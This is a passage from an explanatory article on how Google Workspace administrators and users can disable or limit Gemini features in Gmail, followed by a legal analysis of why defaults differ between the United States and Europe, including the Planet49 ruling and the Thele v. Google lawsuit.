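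Most administrators couldn't see the setting that would have turned Gemini off. Schoon, in *Most Google Workspace admins can't disable Gemini without talking to support*, reported that Google offered it only on Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Plus, but that support staff could unlock it for other customers. Deborah Edwards-Oñoro, a retired web designer with a small Workspace account, described asking for this in Lireo's *Google Workspace Admins May Need to Contact Google Support to Enable Options*. She had to answer "No" about six times in Google's help chat before it offered her a person, who fixed the problem in under three minutes. Three hours later, the Gemini icon was gone from Gmail on her phone.

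In a thread on Google's customer forum, *Ability to disable Gemini Features for Customers on Business SKU*, several administrators on Business plans wrote that they had got the features turned off by filing a support ticket. But one on an older plan had no access to support, and another said support had effectively told them to move to a more expensive plan.

Organisations have some reasons for refusing Gemini that don't arise with personal accounts. One organisation's contracts gave it reason not to use AI widely. An administrator at a branding agency thought the tools were valuable but wanted time to test them and train staff. Another commenter feared that Google would train AI on data covered by US arms-export rules, and someone replied that the terms ruled this out. Google still promises organisations that it never uses their data to train generative models or for advertising, a simpler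 promise than the one it makes to people with personal accounts.

### How the new features reached work accounts in 2026

Google was more cautious with organisations at first. *More personalized and proactive assistance in Gmail coming to business customers* (Barnes, 2026) announced on 19 February that organisations would get AI answers in search and a version of Help Me Write that draws on past emails, chats and files. But Google started with customers in Gemini Alpha, an early-access programme that organisations had to sign up for. Its Gemini Beta programme, which seems to be the same programme under a newer name, is off by default, and Google says only an administrator can turn it on.

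In the general release, by contrast, search answers were on by default. Google began extending them to Business and Enterprise plans on 22 April, as it announced in *Search faster and smarter with AI Overviews in Gmail search* (2026). The personalised Help Me Write followed in May. Enterprise Plus customers also got a preview of AI Inbox that month, according to TechRadar's *Google is making your AI inbox even smarter*. eWeek reported that the worldwide release of thread summaries in June included Workspace accounts too. In October, AI Inbox and Gmail Live began to reach paid plans in the United States.

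The biggest expansion began on 10 November. Until then, summaries and Help Me Write had been available only on "specific Workspace editions". Over up to 15 days, Google turned them on by default for all Workspace users aged 18 and older, and said users could disable them. Google's notice compared the features to an intelligent assistant, and Alamo objected that users had not chosen to turn them on.

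Administrators had little time to prepare. Google lets organisations choose between Rapid Release and Scheduled Release, which usually brings new features later. Scheduled Release gave administrators two extra weeks before AI Inbox arrived. In November both groups started on the same day, so the branding agency's administrator would have had no time for training even on Scheduled Release.

### Setting a default for smart features

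Administrators manage accounts on a website called the Admin console. One control there sets the starting position of the same smart-features settings that individuals see in Gmail. The steps, from Google's instructions, are:

1. Sign in as a super administrator, the type of administrator with the most control.
2. Go to Menu, then "Account", "Account settings" and "Smart features for Google Workspace".
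3. Choose "Set a default", and select on or off for the relevant settings.
4. Save the change and allow up to 24 hours for it to take effect.

The third step is easy to get wrong because Google doesn't set a default if the administrator chooses "Set a default" without selecting the options below it. "Don't set a default experience" leaves the decision to each user. The settings are independent, so an organisation can avoid summaries but keep inbox tabs by setting only the Workspace setting to off. Alamo suggests checking one account the next day, which is sensible because Google doesn't explain how a new default affects people who have already made their own choice.

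Users can override the default in their own settings. An employee who wants flights to appear in Calendar again, for example, can turn the Workspace setting back on, which also brings back the summaries.

According to Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features*, employees can disable Gemini across Workspace for themselves by turning off Workspace smart features, even if their employer leaves everything on in the Admin console. This may not remove Gemini completely, since Engadget still found it in Docs and Sheets after trying this on a work account.

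### Turning Gemini off in Gmail

The stronger control turns off Gemini features and the side panel in Gmail without touching the tabs or Calendar events:

1. In the Admin console, go to Menu, then "Generative AI" and "Gemini for Workspace".
2. Click "Feature access".
3. To change only some accounts, select a department or a group.
4. Click "Edit" next to Gmail, choose "Off" and click "Save".

An administrator no longer has to be a super administrator to do this, but does need a permission called "Gemini Settings".

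In its November notice, Google told all administrators that "you can choose to disable Gemini features in Gmail" and mentioned no limit. But the newest list on the help page it linked to for instructions covers only Enterprise Standard, Enterprise Plus, Education Plus and two education add-ons, Teaching and Learning and Google AI Pro for Education. It includes none of the Business plans. Alamo checked eight days after the announcement and also found only the two Enterprise plans and a few education ones.

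The list has grown since early 2025, when Google named only the two Enterprise plans. An intermediate version included AI Ultra Access, a paid add-on that the current version omits. Customers with that add-on should check their own console before relying on either of those versions.

Google has already built a switch that separates Gemini from Gmail's older features, which undermines the idea that it couldn't easily do so. Hawkins, who wanted Gemini in Docs but not in email, would probably be happy with the switch, but Google doesn't offer it to individuals or to most small businesses. It also turns off Help Me Write, so it wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted to remove only the summaries.

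Google may still unlock the switch on Business plans if an administrator asks support. The successful requests described above are from early 2025, and Google doesn't mention this in its current instructions, but asking costs less than upgrading.

### Limiting what Gemini can search

Organisations on cheaper plans got another control in April 2026. Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026) describes a system that searches a user's email, files, chats and calendar for material Gemini can use. Administrators can exclude any of these sources, for everyone or for selected accounts. The option is under "Workspace Intelligence" in the same "Gemini for Workspace" menu and is available on all three Business plans and the nonprofit plan.

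Excluding Gmail as a source stops Gemini from searching the inbox for relevant messages, but Gemini can still read what the user has open, so thread summaries probably still work. Google recommends keeping every source on and warns that the company may change which features depend on them.

| Administrator control | Available on | Effect in Gmail | Can users turn Gemini back on? | Time to take effect |
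|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart features default | No plan limit given | Turns off all features under the chosen setting, including older ones | Yes | Up to 24 hours |
| Gemini switch under "Feature access" | Two Enterprise plans, Education Plus and two education add-ons | Turns off Gemini features and the side panel | No | Up to 24 hours, according to Google support in 2025 |
| Gmail as a Workspace Intelligence source | Most paid plans and the nonprofit plan | May remove search answers and AI Inbox | No | Up to 48 hours |

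People on Workspace Individual, a plan for one-person businesses, have no Admin console. They have to use the settings in Gmail, as someone with a personal account would.

### Features without their own control

When Google released AI Inbox to paying organisations in October, it told administrators, "There is no admin control for this feature." Releasebot's *Gmail Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the notice. Digital Matters' *Gmail AI Inbox and Gmail Live Reach Workspace* (2026), a guide for nonprofits, repeated this and added that staff could hide AI Inbox themselves.

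AI Inbox has no switch of its own, but Google says users may lose it if an administrator excludes Gmail from Workspace Intelligence. Doing so also removes AI answers in search. Because Google doesn't say that AI Inbox will definitely disappear, an administrator who wants to remove it could test the exclusion on one account first.

AI Inbox has a button that marks all the emails on a topic as read. In an office where several people share an inbox and use unread messages as their to-do list, one person could accidentally clear a colleague's tasks.

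Gmail Live, the voice search, is on by default for organisations with Gemini and follows their existing smart-features settings. Mehta reported that administrators can turn it off. On a Business plan, though, they may have to change the smart-features default to do so, and users can reverse that.

### Schools and the age limit

Most schoolchildren should not see the features Google extended in November, which are for users aged 18 and older. Under-18s with school accounts can't use Workspace Intelligence either. Google lets schools control access to its services by age, so the limit works only if a school has the right ages in its system.

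The limit applies to the person using Gemini, not to the person whose writing it processes. If a 15-year-old shares an essay with a teacher, Workspace Intelligence can use the essay to help the teacher, even though the pupil can't use Workspace Intelligence. A school that has told parents its pupils don't use Gemini may want to explain this too.

Universities are more exposed to the November change because nearly all their students are adults. Their options depend on their plan. Education Plus has the Gemini switch for Gmail, but Education Fundamentals and Education Standard aren't listed as having it, and they don't support Workspace Intelligence. Unless they have one of the add-ons, colleges on those two plans have only a default that students and staff can change. Some may prefer to let people decide anyway. Lafayette College, for example, publishes instructions for turning the features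 off individually.

### An example: keeping summaries out of payroll and legal email

Suppose an American firm with 15 employees wants to stop Gemini from summarising email in its payroll and legal inboxes, but is happy for everyone else to use it. Each of the two inboxes is a separate Workspace account.

Alamo recommends that a company review its inboxes one by one and record which should have AI and why. It should then choose the default that suits most of them and change the exceptions by hand. In this case, that means leaving smart features on by default and turning them off in two accounts.

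On Business Standard, someone signs in to each of the two accounts and turns off the Workspace setting, which removes the summaries but keeps the tabs. The firm can't lock this choice, so the bookkeeper could later undo it by accepting one of Gmail's prompts to turn smart features back on.

The firm can enforce less on this plan. It can exclude Gmail from Workspace Intelligence for the two accounts, which should stop AI answers in search within 48 hours and may remove AI Inbox. For the summaries, it has to either rely on a written rule and an occasional check or persuade Google support to unlock the Gemini switch.

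On Enterprise Standard, the administrator puts both accounts in a group and turns Gemini off in Gmail for that group, while the firm's other 13 employees keep their summaries. Group settings override department settings, so the two accounts can stay in their usual departments. The bookkeeper can't reverse the change, which might take a few hours, as it did for Edwards-Oñoro, or a full day.

Even then, the bookkeeper could open Google Docs and ask Gemini about a payroll email, because turning Gemini off in one app doesn't stop it from using that app's data in another. To prevent that, the firm would have to turn Gemini off for the group in Docs and the other apps too.

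The group should also include everyone regularly copied in on payroll or legal email, since Gemini can otherwise summarise it in their inboxes. In a firm of 15, that might be half the staff.

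## Why is Gemini in Gmail on by default in the United States and off in Europe?

The main reason is that the laws on consent differ. Google says that in Europe it relies on users' consent to use their email for smart features, and European law doesn't count leaving a pre-ticked box ticked as consent. The United States has no general law that requires Google to ask first. Two Google users have argued in court that older American privacy laws forbid what Google did, but a judge dismissed their first complaint in July 2026 without deciding whether the default was legal.

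### Where smart features start off

According to Google, smart features are off by default for people who live in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the United Kingdom, Switzerland or Japan. This applies to all three settings, so it affects inbox tabs as well as Gemini. For work accounts, the default depends on where the organisation's domain is based. Someone in Paris who works for an American company could therefore find the features on in their work account and off in their personal one.

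People in these places should get Gmail without the Promotions tab, travel cards or summaries unless they opt in. When Google introduced the choice in a 2020 pop-up, it warned that refusing would "disable or degrade the performance of the features" (9to5Google, 2020), but said people could change their minds at any time.

Work accounts in Europe and Japan had a similar arrangement. Google's older help page *Turn on or off Gmail, Chat, and Meet smart features and personalization* says that if the administrator doesn't choose a setting, Gmail shows each user a pop-up to choose one.

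A European who accepted this setting in 2020, before Gemini existed, agreed to a much more modest set of features than it controls now.

The default was only one reason Europeans didn't see Gemini in January. Google offered free thread summaries only in the United States until June, so a German with a free account could have turned on every setting and still not had them. Google said in May that it would expand to more countries "in a way that's consistent with local regulations and our AI principles". Since June, the default has mattered more, because it is now the main reason many Europeans with free accounts don't see the summaries.

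### What counts as consent in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires a company to have one of six legal bases for each use of personal data. One of these is consent, which must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". The person has to express it through a statement or a clear action, and the regulation's preamble says that silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes don't count as consent. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

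The EU's highest court applied this to a pre-ticked box in its *Planet49* judgment of 1 October 2019. Planet49, a German company, had run an online prize draw in 2013. The box on the entry page allowed an advertising company to track entrants with cookies, but they could untick it and still enter. A federation of German consumer organisations sued.

The court ruled that leaving the tick in place wasn't valid consent. It reasoned that nobody can tell whether a person who leaves a box ticked has agreed, because they may not have read the text beside it or even noticed the box. The cookie experiments by Utz and colleagues suggest the court was right to worry about this.

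Gmail's American default works much like a pre-ticked box. ZDNet found smart features already on in new accounts, and users can turn them off. If Google did the same in Germany, it couldn't use the ticked box as proof of consent.

Google may rely on consent because EU law gives email extra protection. The GDPR doesn't ban features that are on by default, and it sometimes lets a company use data without consent, such as when the company needs the data to provide a service the customer signed up for. But a separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, bars anyone other than the users from intercepting or monitoring communications without those users' consent, with some exceptions. EU countries had to extend that protection to webmail by 21 December 2020, about five weeks after Google announced its smart-features settings.

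The timing is suggestive, but Google referred only to regulators and "compliance requirements" and didn't name a law.

The places on Google's list don't all have the same rules. The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Swiss law is looser and generally doesn't require private companies to have consent or another legal basis for each use of personal data. Google may have included Switzerland because treating it like its neighbours was simpler.

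### Consent to provide, "legitimate interests" to improve

In its notice for these countries, Google relies on consent to provide the features, with a separate purpose for each of the three settings. To improve the features, it relies on what the GDPR calls legitimate interests. This legal basis lets a company use people's data without asking first, though they can object. The company must have a good reason, need the data for it, and not override people's own interests or rights.

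A person in Madrid who turns on the Gmail setting to get inbox tabs has consented to the tabs. Google says it may then also use their content to improve smart features, without asking for separate consent. The legitimate interests it lists include developing new products and doing research, which are much broader purposes than sorting email into tabs.

Google limits this to people who have turned on at least one of the settings, and turning a setting off ends both uses for the features under it. But Europeans can't accept the tabs without also accepting the use for improvement.

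In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, accepted that companies could, depending on the case, rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis for developing AI models. Private email is a harder case than most, because people write things there that they wouldn't publish and because the ePrivacy Directive also protects it.

The consent itself is also a problem. The GDPR says consent must be "specific", and its preamble says people should be able to agree separately to different uses of their data where appropriate. Google could argue that personalising Gmail is a single purpose, whether the result is a tab or a summary. A critic could answer that sorting an email and writing a paragraph about it are different enough to need separate consent. The critic seems to have the better argument for people who agreed before Gemini arrived,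 since it is hard to give informed consent to something that doesn't exist yet. But this is an interpretation of the rules, and no court has ruled on the question for Gmail.

Brinkmann found smart features turned on in one European account. If its owner had agreed to them before Google added Gemini to Gmail, the same question would apply there.

People in the EU may face one more choice, because Google says that sharing data with some of its other products can also depend on "DMA linked services". The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts how the largest technology companies combine people's data across their services. Someone who wants restaurant bookings from Gmail to appear in Maps may therefore have to agree in two places.

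### What about Japan?

Google doesn't seem to explain why smart features are off by default in Japan. Its notice gives legal bases for users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, but none for users in Japan. The older page for administrators mentions compliance in general terms and treats Japan and Europe alike.

One likely reason is Japan's Telecommunications Business Act, which protects the secrecy of communications. Japanese regulators generally expect a provider to get clear consent before it uses the content of messages for anything other than delivering them, and a clause in the terms of service usually isn't enough. In 2020, parliament passed an amendment, effective April 2021, that made the act easier to enforce against foreign companies, so Google would have known about it when it designed the settings. This explanation fits, but it is an inference.

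### Why American law leaves more room

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR. Congress has passed privacy laws for particular kinds of data, such as medical and credit records, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A company that describes its defaults accurately and lets users turn them off often faces little legal risk.

Even California, which has one of the strictest state privacy laws, mostly lets a business use people's data until they object. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people tell a business to stop selling their data. It classes the contents of email as sensitive, but in general that only gives people a right to limit how a business uses them.

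Runbox's *Are AI tools such as Gmail’s Gemini accessing your emails?* describes this as the usual American model, in which companies turn on data collection and AI features and leave users to turn them off. Runbox sells a rival email service, but its general description is fair. TechRepublic's *Google Faces Gmail Lawsuit Over Hidden AI Training Settings* (2026) criticizes a "two-tiered privacy system" in which Americans get less protection. This is fair as a comparison of defaults, but the article also repeats the disputed claim about AI training as fact. It says Google enabled smart features "across all user accounts", then explains that they are off in Europe.

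People who want to challenge an American default therefore tend to use laws written for other problems. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, described a shift in such lawsuits from AI in call centres towards consumer-facing features and training tools that consumers may not see. Its examples include a lawsuit accusing the design software company Figma of opting customers into AI training by default, and *Thele v. Google*, which makes five kinds of claim. The last column of the table lists difficulties that Google could raise, though the court hasn't ruled on any of them.

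| Claim in *Thele* | What it covers, roughly | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| California Invasion of Privacy Act | Secretly intercepting or recording private communications without everyone's consent | Gemini may only read emails that have already arrived |
| Stored Communications Act (federal) | Getting into stored messages without authorisation | The act exempts access authorised by the company that provides the service |
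| California Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act | Taking or using computer data without permission | Google runs the computers, and users accepted its terms |
| Intrusion upon seclusion | Prying into private matters in a highly offensive way | Gmail's software has processed email for many years |
| Privacy right in California's constitution | Serious invasions of privacy, including by companies | Users can turn the features off |

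California's Invasion of Privacy Act dates from 1967, when the concern was wiretapping. It appeals to plaintiffs because it allows damages of $5,000 per violation, which adds up across millions of Gmail users. It also requires everyone in a conversation to consent, so if it applied to Gemini, the sender of an email might have a claim even if the recipient had turned everything on.

The idea is plausible. In 2013, a judge in the same federal court let much of a lawsuit over Google's scanning of Gmail for advertising go ahead under wiretapping laws. But the next year she refused to let it continue as a class action, partly because users might have learned about the scanning, and so consented to it, in different ways.

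### *Thele v. Google*

Two Google users, one of them named Thele, sued the company on 11 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They proposed a class action, which would let them represent other users too. The date comes from Law360's *Thele v. Google LLC*, which tracks the court record. The users filed the lawsuit eight weeks before the January 2026 launch, so their original complaint can't have been about the free summaries that Americans began to see that month, although the lawsuit is often mentioned alongside the launch.

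The users alleged that Google had secretly turned Gemini on for everyone in Gmail, Chat and Meet in October 2025, after letting people choose whether to use it. People could turn it off, but only by searching through their privacy settings. If they didn't, according to the passage Insurance Journal (2025) quoted, Google used Gemini to "access and exploit the entire recorded history" of their private communications, including every email and attachment.

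These are allegations, and the one about October is doubtful. When similar claims spread online later in November, Google said it hadn't changed anyone's settings, and BGR's writer found an account in which smart features were still off. The word "everyone" is also wrong if Google followed its own rule for Europe and Japan. But the users may have noticed a real change. If they had never looked at the settings, Google adding Gemini to them would feel much like Google switching it on.

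Google asked the court to dismiss the case on 21 January 2026. It denied wrongdoing and argued that the users hadn't alleged "that any specific communication of theirs was ever accessed", according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026).

Judge Noel Wise agreed on 7 July. Federal courts can hear a case only from someone who has suffered, or is about to suffer, a concrete injury, a requirement known as standing. Wise found that the users had described what Gemini could do with an account like theirs, but not what it had done with their own data. For example, they hadn't noticed any targeted advertisements or personalised suggestions that resulted from Gemini using their data.

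Wise ruled that the users also lacked standing to seek a court order against Google, partly because they could "eliminate any risk of future harm by disabling the feature". Vivian Wen, a lawyer whose firm defends technology companies in privacy cases, quoted that passage from the decision.

In *Thele*, the court treated users' ability to turn Gemini off as a reason not to step in. This is almost the reverse of *Planet49*, where it didn't help the company that people could untick the box. The German consumer federation in that case also didn't have to show that the cookies had harmed anyone. An American with the same objection has to satisfy a federal court on the question of harm before it will consider whether the default was legal.

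Wen thought the decision could matter in many other AI privacy cases because it requires plaintiffs to say what a tool did. That is probably right, but the requirement may be easier to meet now than it was in November 2025. Since January, many Americans have seen Gemini's summaries above their messages. A user with a screenshot of one could say which email Gemini had processed and when. They would still have to persuade the judge that a summary only they could see had harmed them.

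Wise gave the users 21 days to amend their complaint. On 18 August, MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported an amended complaint, which accuses Google of turning Gemini on by default "while presenting it as opt-in". That wording puts more emphasis on the claim that Google misled people. No ruling on the amended complaint seems to have been reported by early December, so no court has yet decided whether Google broke the law.

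### Have regulators acted?

It isn't clear whether any regulator examined Gmail's smart-features defaults in 2026. *Thele* is a private lawsuit, and privacy regulators often investigate for years before announcing anything.

In September 2025 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €325 million, partly for showing ads among people's emails in Gmail without their consent. The decision concerned ads and cookies, not Gemini, but it shows that a European regulator can impose a large penalty over Gmail without anyone having to prove the kind of personal injury that Wise required.

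The closest parallel in the United States is a dispute about schools. Free Press Journal's *Google Faces Lawsuit Over Gemini AI In Schools* reported that lawmakers had urged federal agencies to investigate whether Google was forcing AI tools into classrooms. This was only a request for an investigation, and it wasn't about personal Gmail accounts.

The lawsuit in that headline is separate from *Thele*. Eight parents from eight states filed it in a federal court in Texas on 1 December 2026, on behalf of 11 children. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Parents sue Google to force Gemini out of US classrooms*, the parents are not seeking money but want Google to remove Gemini from its school products, which include Gmail, or at least keep it off by default unless a parent gives verifiable consent. The second option would be stricter than the European rule for adults, who can tick the box themselves.

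In November, after another family's lawsuit and protests by parents in several cities, Google had already said it would turn Gemini off by default for student accounts. Schools that keep Google Search still have to accept its AI features. A Google spokesperson said in response to the new lawsuit that schools have "control over the technology in their classrooms". The parents say that administrators struggle to find all the settings.
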